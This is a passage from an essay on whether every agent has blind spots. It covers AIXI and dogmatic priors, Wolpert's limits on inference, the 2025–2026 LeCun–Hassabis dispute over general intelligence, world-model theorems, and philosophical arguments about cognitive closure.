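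Suppose the usual mixture has 1% as much weight as the threatening environment. If the agent switches to the second machine, its expected reward is at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01, because it gets nothing in the threatening environment and at most 1 in the others. If the first machine pays an average of 0.05, the agent will calculate that it should stay there, even if the second pays 0.9. Experience won't correct this, because as long as the agent stays, both parts of the prior predict exactly the same observations, so their relative weights don't change.

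Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI never makes the one observation that would correct it in this example. Its predictions about its own course of action become accurate, but it remains wrong about the alternative. Premise 4 requires a case like this, in which an agent's initial predisposition limits what it can learn later. Leike and Hutter add that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing. The threat does not work if AIXI maximizes only its next reward, and AIXI leaves the policy if the rewards it expects from following it fall low enough.

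The theorem applies to a wide range of agents that learn by updating probabilities. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to sets of environments that do not contain the agent's own mixture. But the dogmatic prior is artificial, designed so that the agent cannot use results from one slot machine to learn about the other. Under a more ordinary prior, those results are evidence about how slot machines work in general, and the agent can use them to judge the second machine before playing it.

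### Why the score depends on the machine

Legg and Hutter's formula implicitly includes a choice of prior, because the length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the universal machine that runs it, much as the length of an ordinary program depends on the programming language. This choice is fairly harmless for Solomonoff's learner, because switching machines changes the limit on its errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that no such guarantee exists for AIXI.

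In the two-door example, one can rig the score by choosing a machine on which the environment with the good left door has a very short program and 99.9% of the total weight. Any policy that goes left then scores above 0.999, and any policy that goes right scores below 0.001, however well it would do in other environments. Using similar constructions, Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. They also show that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can come as close as one likes to the top score on a suitably chosen machine.

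Requiring that a short program be enough to translate between a machine and some standard machine would not rule out strange machines like the one behind the dogmatic prior in the example above. That machine needs at most seven extra bits to run programs written for the standard one. Translating in the other direction takes a longer program, but much of the extra length is a description of the favoured policy, which is very short if the policy is to do nothing. The requirement also doesn't settle which machine should be the standard. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller's attempt to single out a natural machine failed.

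Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice could matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from sources of interest and training a general predictor on it. The data would then determine which environments count most. This makes the predictor more useful, but its intelligence is no longer universal because it is weighted toward the problems people care about.

Leike and Hutter also examine a standard that doesn't depend on weights. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this standard, but every other policy meets it too. If a rival acts differently from a given policy at some point, there is a computable environment that leads both to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the given policy's action and 0 forever after any other action.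 The rival does worse in that environment, so it cannot do at least as well in every environment.

This confirms a weak form of premise 2. Among agents that act in all computable environments, any improvement in some environments makes performance worse in at least one other. The proof sets no lower limit on that other environment's weight. In an environment that punishes action, an agent that had learned medicine, physics and engineering would do worse than one that does nothing, but this gives us little reason to prefer the inactive agent.

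### Exploration and traps

The natural remedy for a dogmatic prior is to make the agent explore even when it calculates that exploring isn't worthwhile. Researchers judge such agents by their *shortfall*, the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the most any agent could expect from the same position. *Strong asymptotic optimality* requires the shortfall to shrink to zero in every computable environment, while *weak asymptotic optimality* requires this only of the shortfall's average over time, which allows occasional lapses.

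According to Leike and Hutter, Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no agent can meet the strong standard. Laurent Orseau had shown a year earlier that AIXI fails to meet even the weak one. But Lattimore later designed BayesExp, an agent that adds exploration to AIXI's method and meets the weak standard whichever universal machine supplies the prior. A dogmatic prior therefore cannot hold it back forever.

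The weak standard is seriously flawed because it compares an agent's reward only with the best still possible from its current position. An agent that has gone through the bad door receives 0 forever, but so would any other agent in its position, so its shortfall is zero and it counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter call such places *traps*. They point out that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

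Agents therefore have to choose between two blind spots. A cautious agent may never discover that an action it avoids is the best one, while an agent that tries everything will eventually do something it cannot undo. More computing power does not remove this dilemma, because the agent can get the missing information only by taking an irreversible action.

A universal learner's shortfall does disappear in some environments without traps. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem that the shortfall goes to zero without any added exploration if the past affects the future only through the current state, the agent can always get back to any state, and the agent gives enough weight to the distant future. In the real world some mistakes are fatal, but people can learn about many of them from small experiments, theory or the fate of others.

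### Agents that share a world with their equals

AIXI has another blind spot that exploration would not fix. It considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers contains a second AIXI. It also cannot represent itself as part of the world.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why simply adding the missing hypotheses does not work. Suppose two agents play a game, and each has a list of strategies the other might use. Each works out its best strategy, which may not be on the other's list. If the second agent adds the first agent's strategy to its list, its own best strategy may change to one that is missing from the first agent's list. Adding that one can change the first agent's strategy in turn, and so on. The agents need lists that already include the best strategies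 for agents with those lists. Theorists call this the *grain-of-truth problem*, because an agent can only learn the truth if it gives the truth some weight from the start.

Meulemans and colleagues report that earlier work had solved the problem for agents that treat themselves as separate from their environment. The agents in their paper instead predict their own actions as well as their observations, and each hypothesis they consider describes a whole universe that includes the agent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor exists, the Reflective Universal Inductor, that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Such agents come to predict each other correctly. Two identical copies can also cooperate in games where betrayal is the rational choice under standard game theory, because each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's.

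This construction widens the range of hypotheses while still preferring simple ones, which removes a blind spot that seemed to be built into universal agents. It is still an ideal, since by Legg's argument no computable predictor could cover all computable universes. The convergence theorem behind these agents also covers only events that actually occur, so it does not guarantee correct beliefs about actions that no agent takes.

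### What no device can infer about its own universe

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved that one limit applies to anything that belongs to the universe it makes claims about, even a machine more powerful than any computer.

Wolpert defines an *inference device* by how someone sets it up and the yes-or-no conclusion it reaches. Both depend on the history of the universe, since the device is part of the universe. A device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. The definition covers prediction, observation and memory.

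For every device, there is a yes-or-no quantity that it cannot infer. One such quantity is "yes" whenever the device concludes "no", and "no" whenever it concludes "yes". To answer correctly whether this quantity is "yes", the device would have to conclude "yes" exactly when it concludes "no", which is impossible under any setup.

In a universe with fixed laws, a computer can be unable to answer a question correctly even if the question doesn't mention the computer. Suppose a computer will show "yes" or "no" at noon, and consider all the states the universe could be in at one o'clock if it shows "yes". The computer is asked whether the universe at one o'clock will be in a state outside that set. If it shows "yes", the true answer is no, and if it shows "no", the true answer is yes. Wolpert notes that the computer cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly even if someone stores the right answer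 in it beforehand.

The proof makes no assumptions about physics and does not rely on chaos or quantum uncertainty. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that the limits would hold even for agents that could compute more than any Turing machine and send signals faster than light. Wolpert concludes that, in this limited sense, the physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong to think that enough knowledge of the present would allow unerring prediction of the future.

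Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity, some device can infer it. So when one device cannot answer a question, another can, which makes the question a true blind spot for the first. This is the most general support for premise 3, since it applies to every physical agent that draws conclusions about its universe. But it guarantees only one failure per device, on a question tied to the device's own answer. Wolpert says that such limits often do not matter, because people usually want a device to infer a particular set of things, not everything. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey that includes Wolpert's theorem, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) find diagonal arguments behind most of the limits on deduction that they list. They conclude that these limits rule out 100% guarantees of security, which is a much weaker claim than a limit on how capable a system can become.

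## General and universal intelligence: the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

The universal learners of the last section are ideals that nobody could build. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had humans and existing AI systems in mind when they argued about general intelligence in December 2025. LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was about to leave Meta. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and has a Nobel Prize.

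### The exchange of December 2025

LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. For example, he said people play chess badly because they can't search many lines of play quickly or hold them all in memory. He added that computers have been able to solve calculus problems for decades, but robots still can't do what a cat can.

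Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the lesson of the no-free-lunch theorems, that a finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it is meant to learn. But he held that a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He wrote that brains are approximate Turing machines, as are foundation models, the large AI models that companies adapt to many uses. He found it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

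In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors gave a longer answer in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), where they deny confusing general with universal intelligence. They argue that people have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to adapt to any computable task. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, they say it can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems" because its memory, time and attention are limited. They believe that people feel general because people can't perceive their own blind spots. In the same month, LeCun told a summit in India that people can only imagine problems they can understand, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

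His examples don't fit this last claim well. He mentions chess, route planning and equation solving, and the paper adds echolocation. People know they are bad at these things and have built machines to do them. The examples show that unaided humans have blind spots, but not that humans are unable to notice them.

### What Turing universality leaves out

In 1936, Alan Turing described an idealised machine that follows a fixed table of rules and reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Some of these machines, including the one behind Solomonoff's prior, are *universal*, meaning they can run any program. A patient person with enough paper can also run any program by carrying out its instructions one at a time.

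Universality is a low bar for intelligence. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, is universal if the grid is large enough. Universality also doesn't depend on speed. If a chess program performs a billion steps a second and takes a minute to choose a move, a person working through the same steps at one per second would need about 1,900 years.

A universal machine also needs the right program. It can run the program that solves a problem, but something else has to find it. Testing every possible program would take too long. Eight typed characters take up 64 bits, and there are about 18 billion billion strings of 64 bits. A machine that tested a billion of them every second would need almost 600 years to test them all, and few useful programs are that short. Premise 1 of the argument from blind spots is that finding the right program takes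 a predisposition.

Hassabis wrote about learning, which is more than running programs. If he meant that one fixed learner could work out anything computable from data alone, a diagonal argument by Shane Legg, his DeepMind co-founder, shows that Hassabis was wrong. He may have meant only that for every computable task, some training would enable a general architecture to do it. This is true of any universal machine, since a teacher who knows the program for a task can give the machine that program, but it doesn't help with problems nobody has solved.

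Hassabis's historical evidence is much stronger than his appeal to Turing universality, because it is a record of what people actually found. People learned physics and built airliners, though none of their ancestors had faced such problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same case in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They note that a falcon would drown in the sea and a whale can't fly, but people, in machines they designed, fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales.

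### Counting the functions a memory can hold

LeCun's claim about a tiny sliver goes back to a calculation in an older interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each fibre is either active or inactive, recognising a pattern means computing a function from a million binary inputs to yes or no. He concluded that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny share of these functions.

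For example, twenty binary inputs can be set in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways. A function gives a yes or a no for each setting, so there are 2^1,048,576 functions. If an agent has one million bits of memory and otherwise fixed hardware, its memory can be in at most 2^1,000,000 states. Each state determines how the agent answers every input, so the agent can hold at most that many functions. This is at most 2^−48,576 of the total, or less than one in 10^14,622.

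Learning doesn't remove this limit, because the agent has to keep what it learns in the same memory. A different predisposition would change which functions fit but not how many, just as a different order of codes did on the lock. Extra memory helps when there are few inputs. With 1,048,576 bits, about 131 kilobytes, the agent could store a complete table of answers for any one of the functions. But each additional input doubles the size of the table, and with 300 inputs it would have more entries than atoms in the observable universe.

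A million binary inputs can take 2^1,000,000 combinations of values, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) Boolean functions of those inputs. (In the interview, LeCun gives the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, which understates his case.) Because there are so many functions, the sparse-coverage claim, that every agent fails on nearly all possible problems, is true of any physical agent if every function counts equally.

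However, almost all of these functions are patternless. Suppose the agent with twenty inputs uses its million bits to store programs and has time to run them. Leaving aside some overhead, it can then hold any function that a program of up to a million bits computes. It misses only functions whose shortest program is longer than that, and these can't be described even 5% more briefly than by the full table of 1,048,576 answers. For nearly all of them, knowing half of the answers doesn't help in guessing the rest. An agent loses little by missing these functions, because nobody could pose one without writing out most of the table, and compression experiments by Goldblum and colleagues suggest that real problems are seldom like this.

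LeCun partly accepts this reply. In the interview he compares what people can't perceive to heat. We can know only a few numbers about a gas, such as its pressure and temperature, and physicists call the rest entropy. He adds that the molecules might be moving in a highly structured way that people aren't wired to notice. Even if they are, the gas laws work well without any knowledge of that structure. Goldfeder and colleagues accept more of the reply, because they restrict their own goal for AI to tasks with some utility, to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless ones.

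The reply doesn't cover everything people miss, though. A brain can't store arbitrary programs, and it fails on some functions with short descriptions. In the same AI Podcast interview, LeCun imagines cutting an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting its fibres in a random but fixed order. He is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, and after the operation, signals from nearby points in the world would arrive far apart in the brain.

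This thought experiment describes a blind spot exactly. The scrambled signal carries all the information of the original, and a neural network with no built-in preference for neighbouring points would learn from it as easily as from ordinary pictures. If LeCun is right about the child, the cause is a predisposition, not a lack of information or memory. This blind spot hardly affects people, since no eye delivers scrambled pictures. A scientist could also undo the scrambling by recording which fibres tend to be active together, because neighbouring points in a scene usually look alike.

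What matters is how many problems people miss that have a pattern and are worth solving. Counting functions gives no estimate of this.

### The case for specialised systems

Goldfeder and colleagues use chess to show that judgments of ability depend on the standard of comparison. They conclude that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player in history, is good only by human standards. He is far better than other people, but computers easily beat him, and writing a program that does so is no longer difficult.

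LeCun said on a podcast that people lack the speed and memory for chess, which would make their weakness at it a shortage of resources. The paper's point that strong play isn't computationally hard suggests instead that the brain has enough resources but organises them for other things. Chess is a blind spot only if this second explanation is right. Either way, the gap is in what one person can do unaided, and it has closed if we count a group of people with computers as the agent.

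Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that AI developers should stop aiming for generality. If an agent spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the energy for each approaches zero, so an agent that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will do better on them. They add that training one network on several tasks can make it worse at each, and that planning across arbitrary environments is intractable in the worst case. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as proof of what a specialist can do, and conclude that different systems should handle tasks as unlike as protein folding and folding laundry.

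The energy argument assumes that work on one task does nothing for the others. Suppose each of 100 tasks requires the same nine hours of groundwork, such as learning to read, plus one hour of its own practice. A hundred specialists would need 1,000 hours in total, but a single generalist would need only 109. The paper acknowledges that shared structure can help. An agent can also wait until a task comes up and then put all its energy into that one, rather than prepare for every task in advance.

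The history of game-playing programs partly supports each side. Deep Blue, which IBM built for chess, couldn't play even checkers. AlphaGo was made for Go, but as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a variant of its algorithm broke previous records in chess, and the same algorithm also excelled at Atari games. The more general method beat the one designed for chess alone. But DeepMind trained the system separately for each game, so each trained version was still a specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues account for this by distinguishing knowledge of a domain, which they think designers need less and less, from concentration on a domain, which they think still helps.

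They also see large models that send each query to one of several specialised parts as a concession to specialisation. This is a fair point about how to build such a model, but it isn't evidence that the model's coverage is narrow, because a system with many specialised parts can still solve a wide range of problems.

In place of artificial general intelligence (AGI), they propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which they define as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They do not specify what makes a task useful.

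Goldfeder and colleagues believe that every agent has blind spots and that agents cover only a tiny part of the space of possible problems, but they don't think blind spots put a ceiling on intelligence near the human level. If they did, they could hardly set the goal they do, because they criticise other definitions of AGI as infeasible and offer theirs as one that can be met.

Their goal is also very close to what Hassabis calls general intelligence, since both are about being able to learn new tasks rather than having mastered them all. They admit that their definition nearly matches François Chollet's, but they object to the word "general". They reply to the charge of quibbling that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field, because researchers who mistake human intelligence for general intelligence may settle for imitating humans.

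Behind their verbal dispute, LeCun and Hassabis have a more practical disagreement about how to reach human-level intelligence and how soon. LeCun thinks that large language models are a dead end on the way there. Hassabis himself said at Davos in January 2026 that AI systems at the time were "nowhere near" human-level intelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported. By May he thought AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder (2026). The argument from blind spots doesn't settle this disagreement.

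### Routes and maps

Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree, which lets them avoid the question of whether humans are "really" general. An agent is more general if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments. They admit that this definition is informal, since they can't say how to count environments or challenges, and that no mature theory of generality exists yet. But they think the comparison between humans and mice, or between AlphaGo and Deep Blue, is clear enough without one. They suggest asking how much an agent can learn rather than how much it knows.

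They illustrate the difference with two women who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes from her house to the hardware store, the grocery and her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere and plan around rush-hour traffic. A town with 100 destinations has 9,900 routes between them, and Beth can work out all of them from one map. If many problems share a structure in this way, an agent with little memory can solve a great many of them, and the counting argument does not rule this out.

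Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent needs something like Beth's map to be general in one specific sense. Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states, can always see which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with some fixed probability. The agent receives goals made up of a series of sub-goals, and it must do nearly as well as the best possible agent on every goal with up to *n* sub-goals. They showed that anyone who can watch the agent choose can estimate the probabilities that govern the environment to within a known error.

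Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. An observer lets an agent choose between going left, which succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times in 100 pulls, and going right, which succeeds if it opens more than *k* times. A competent agent goes right if *k* is 10 and left if *k* is 60. By repeating the offer with different values of *k*, the observer finds that the agent switches at about 30, and so learns that the door opens about 30% of the time. The agent could not have chosen well without this information, whether or not it uses it to plan.

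The largest possible error for one outcome of one action is √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))). Here *P* is the true probability of the outcome, and *δ* is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible chance of success. With *δ* at 10%, the formula gives these limits:

| Sub-goals (*n*) | Error for a 50% outcome | Error for a 1% outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10.5 points | 2.1 points |
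| 501 | 3.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 5,001 | 1.1 points | 0.2 points |

The agent's knowledge has to improve as its goals get longer, but the table also shows where it can stay ignorant. With 51 sub-goals, an error of 2.1 points is larger than the probability of the rare outcome, so the agent could be unaware that this outcome ever happens. Richens and colleagues note that an agent that is imperfect, or handles only goals of limited length, need not learn about unlikely events. The theorem fails for agents that look just one step ahead, because nobody can recover the probabilities from their choices.

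*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, as long as their chance of success is more than half of the best possible. Its proof also needs far fewer goals, because choices between two sequences are enough. For example, the agent might choose between one pull that opens the door and three pulls in a row that leave it shut. If the door opens 30% of the time, the chances are 30% and 34.3%, so a perfect agent chooses the three failures. It chooses the single success over four failures in a row, which have a 24% chance. From these two choices, an observer can infer that the probability of the door opening is between about 27.6% and 31.8%.

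Cifuentes proves that his version of the theorem for random choices holds even if the agent can't see which state it is in. He warns that this result is weaker than it sounds because the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can reach one without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. He adds that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false, since the proof relies on an agent that wanders at random until it reaches the state it needs.

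Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can handle long, varied tasks without learning a world model, which supports LeCun's long-standing argument that AI needs one. Hassabis can point out that such a model is a single body of knowledge that can, in principle, serve any goal in its environment, so generality is more than a long list of separate skills. But this result applies to one fixed environment. Richens and colleagues explain that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of causes. Knowing that two things change together is enough only until someone interferes with one of them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers a related case, in which the agent must work out from its own experience what kind of environment it is in and hold that knowledge in memory.

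Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke the theorem's main assumption. They generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it, varying the length of the records. Every agent failed completely on some goals. Even so, the researchers recovered the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. These agents had the blind spots that LeCun insists on and, within their environment, the broad competence that Hassabis calls general. The environment was tiny, however, so the result is weak evidence about human brains.

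## Whether some problems are closed to a mind by its make-up

LeCun's remark that people can only imagine problems they can understand resembles an older idea in philosophy. Since the 1970s, the linguist Noam Chomsky and several philosophers have argued that a mind may be unable to form the concepts a problem requires. Extra time, memory and data would not help such a mind solve the problem. If they are right, this would support premise 3, that every agent has blind spots, because some thinkers could not even entertain the right hypothesis. The theorems about learners support the premise differently, since they concern agents that favour the wrong hypothesis.

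### McGinn on consciousness

The philosopher Colin McGinn called this condition *cognitive closure* in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce an understanding of it. He writes that minds have different "biases and blindspots", so a monkey may be able to understand something a rat cannot, and a human something a monkey cannot.

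McGinn thinks the explanation of consciousness is closed to the human mind. He is sure that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how brain activity produces experience. But he sees only two ways to form a concept of P and argues that both fail.

McGinn considers two ways we might discover P, the property of the brain that would explain consciousness. The first is introspection, which teaches us what pain is like but never shows us how pain depends on the brain. The second is studying the brain. Our senses show us things in space, and McGinn says we can't imagine any spatial property that would explain why a brain is conscious. Scientists also infer things they can't see, such as molecules, but he argues that they only introduce what they need to explain their physical data. Since those data can be explained without mentioning consciousness, he concludes that such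 inferences will never lead anyone to P.

He also uses bats to argue that people cannot grasp a general theory of how brains produce experience. Such a theory would cover bats, so anyone who grasped it would understand what it is like to find one's way by echoes, but people can't form a concept of that experience.

Neither argument is conclusive. The first treats introspection and brain research separately, but a theory needs to explain the correlation between their findings. Researchers who collect both kinds of data have a reason to introduce concepts that neither kind would require alone. As for the argument about bats, someone blind from birth can learn how eyes respond to light and predict which colours other people will confuse. She doesn't know what red looks like, but it would be odd to say the science of colour vision is closed to her.

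If McGinn is right, though, consciousness may be a blind spot in the strict sense, because he does not think the problem is hard in itself. Consciousness appeared early in evolution, so he suspects its explanation is simpler than a theory of language. He adds that a large increase in general intelligence would not help our descendants if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection.

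### The argument from a fixed make-up

Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve in principle, from *mysteries*, which they are not. He compares people with rats, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires right turns at prime-numbered forks (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and so on) and left turns at the rest. A rat might memorise the first few turns, but it could not work out the next one. The rat's brain is surely big enough for the task, since a very short computer program can test whether a number is prime.

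The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, gave the name *epistemic boundedness* to the idea that the mind's structure limits which problems people can solve and so what they can know. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) explain in *The end of science?* that his argument does not depend on evolution. Fodor held that the built-in structure of any finite cognitive system restricts what it can represent, and he called the idea of an unbounded system "just incoherent".

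These writers share an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. Every mind has a fixed make-up.
2. A make-up that enables some thoughts excludes others.
3. We can see this in rats, which can learn mazes but cannot grasp prime numbers.
4. Humans are animals too, and there is no reason to think they are exempt.

Therefore some problems are closed to humans.

Boudry and colleagues report two further considerations in favour of the view that some problems are closed to the human mind. Chomsky considers it a truism, for anyone who accepts modern biology, that human cognition has limits. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that a brain capable of understanding the whole universe would have been wasteful under natural selection, since our ancestors didn't need one to have children.

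Step 2 is less obvious than it looks, because a fixed make-up can have unlimited uses. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number. But an unlimited system can still leave things out. Adding a decimal point lets us write infinitely many more numbers exactly, but not one third, because its 3s never end. Whether a make-up excludes anything important therefore depends on its details. *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (Vlerick, 2017) makes the related point that biology can constrain science without closing any part of the world to us.

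Step 4 is also open to challenge. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be limited like adding machines, while people are more like a universal computer, which fails only at tasks that need infinite resources. An engineer who had studied only adding machines would be badly wrong about what computers can do. If rats and people differ in this way, we can learn little about our own limits from theirs.

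### Whether people can explain anything

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people *universal explainers*, meaning that they can in time understand anything that can be understood. He argues that whatever another mind does to understand something is a computation, which a person with enough time and paper could also carry out. Minds would then differ only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with machines. Deutsch considers the idea that something is intelligible to other minds but never to ours no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

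Thane Ruthenis reaches a similar conclusion in his AI safety essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. He argues that people can model any mathematical object and that everything in the world can be described as one. When a system has too many parts to keep in mind, people group them, so that a series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market. These larger units follow new rules, but people have managed to learn such rules in areas ranging from subatomic particles to storytelling. Some systems may be too complex for a brain to hold, but he regards this as a quantitative limit that pen and paper can ease.

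People can carry out any computation, but this does not show that they can understand everything, because carrying out a computation is not enough for understanding. Suppose a trainer taught a rat the few dozen simple rules of a small universal machine, so that it read a symbol, pressed a lever to change it and moved one place along a tape. With enough time and tape, the rat could carry out any computation too, including testing whether a number is prime, but it still wouldn't understand prime numbers.

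Deutsch can reply that rats don't create explanations and people do. This is true, but his case then depends on people being able to create every explanation, which is a much stronger claim than that they can follow any set of instructions. He supports it by pointing to other systems that became universal through small changes, such as number systems. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, while ten digits are enough to write any whole number. But the digits are universal only for whole numbers, and human explanations might be unlimited in the same way and still leave something out.

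Ruthenis also argues that any agent in a world larger than its own mind must be able to model anything, because it never knows what it will encounter next. Rats are a counterexample, because they do well in such a world by modelling the few parts that affect them most.

### What language and tools add

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a different objection to the comparison with animals. A rat can't solve problems about prime numbers or even wonder about them, but people have language, so they can pose questions that they don't yet know how to answer. According to Dennett, if you state a question and declare it unanswerable, you have already begun "the very process that might well prove you wrong" (quoted by Boudry and colleagues).

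In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett also used Chomsky's linguistics against him. Chomsky showed how a finite grammar lets speakers understand an unlimited number of sentences. Dennett asked why people shouldn't be able to understand the solution to a problem if it can be written in English sentences.

A mind might understand each sentence of a solution without understanding the solution, just as a bright child might follow the grammar of every sentence in a physics textbook without understanding the physics. The solution might also need a word for a concept that nobody has. People can acquire some concepts second-hand, as when someone who knows little biology thinks about genes by relying on biologists and their instruments, but somebody has to form the concept first.

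Boudry and colleagues reply to the argument from a fixed make-up by asking what exactly is supposed to be closed to us. We can't see ultraviolet light or hear ultrasound, but instruments turn them into something we can see or hear. No scientist could model the world's climate unaided, yet scientists do it with mathematics and computers. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the physicists involved understand it collectively. *On Fodor's Problem* adds that people mostly think in private, for seconds or minutes at a time and often without external support, so we have no reason to expect a lone thinker to match what science can do.

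They also distinguish between representing something accurately and being able to imagine it. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Nobody can picture one, but counting its corners and edges is easy. Sliding a square at right angles to itself sweeps out a cube. This doubles the square's 4 corners to 8 and its 4 edges to 8, and the 4 moving corners trace out 4 more edges, for a total of 12. Sliding the cube in a fourth direction doubles its corners to 16 and its edges to 24, and the 8 moving corners trace out 8 more edges, for a total of 32.

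Quantum mechanics is a more important case. Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it, yet its predictions are extremely accurate. If people count as closed to the quantum world, then closure is compatible with successful science. If they don't, feeling baffled is poor evidence of closure. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) had already raised this objection against McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. It weakens his appeals to our sense of mystery more than his claim that neither introspection nor brain research could supply the concept of P, which would leave us unable even to represent the answer.

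Even the limits of imagination can shift. Boudry and colleagues point out that physicists develop a feel for quantum mechanics after years of practice and can often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why. Analogies also help, and one can build on another. Ernest Rutherford compared electrons circling a nucleus to planets circling the sun, and Isaac Newton had earlier explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop.

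The paper uses a thought experiment to show how easy it is to underestimate a species. Alien anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago, observe that humans evolved among medium-sized, slow-moving objects, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time. Human biology has hardly changed since then, but humans now use the theory of curved space-time in satellite navigation.

Boudry and colleagues expect that if science reaches its limits, each step will be harder than the last, like sinking into a swamp rather than hitting a wall. They challenge their opponents to prove that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring us closer to solving a supposed mystery. Nobody could prove this, since nobody knows what tools people will invent. But the difficulty of proving closure doesn't make it unlikely, and Boudry and colleagues accept that some parts of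 reality may never be fully represented.

### Recognising a closed problem from inside

McGinn holds that people can notice a problem whose solution is closed to them. He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, as the philosopher David Hume thought human minds did. This mind might notice that heating a gas in a sealed container makes it press harder on the walls, and wonder why. But it could never think of molecules, so it would stay puzzled forever.

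However, a concept that humans can't form is hard to tell from one that nobody has formed yet, because the puzzlement feels the same. In the seventeenth century, John Locke concluded that people would never have a true science of matter, because their ideas of it depended too closely on perception. McGinn concedes that Locke now seems to have been wrong. *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* observes that culture and history, as well as biology, may restrict our concepts.

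Boudry and colleagues argue that McGinn's position is paradoxical because, to know that consciousness will always be a mystery, he would have to know its nature, the nature of the human mind and why the two don't match, which is more than his own theory allows. But people can sometimes prove that a method will fail to solve a problem without knowing the solution. Someone who knows only decimals can divide 1 by 3, see that the remainder is 1 at every step, and conclude that the digits will never end. A similar proof about people would require an exact account of how they form concepts. McGinn later proposed that people understand things by breaking them into simple elements that combine according to laws, but Boudry and colleagues find this speculative and remote from current cognitive science.

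People might be unable even to state some problems. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) compares us with a paramecium, a single-celled organism that cannot conceive of a question. He asks whether understanding the world might require something equally far beyond us. Dennett's point about language doesn't settle this, because it applies only to questions that people can put into words. Wolpert considers human language "horribly limited", though it may be our most important aid to thinking, and he suspects that mathematics is limited in the same way as a result. All our mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols, and he finds it suspicious that reality would fit the only format we can use.

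Wolpert gives only a partial, indirect answer to the question of whether there are things humans can't conceive of, and we seem unable to answer it fully ourselves. We can't give an example of such a thing, because we can conceive of anything we can describe. Our lack of examples doesn't show that no such things exist, since we would have none either way.

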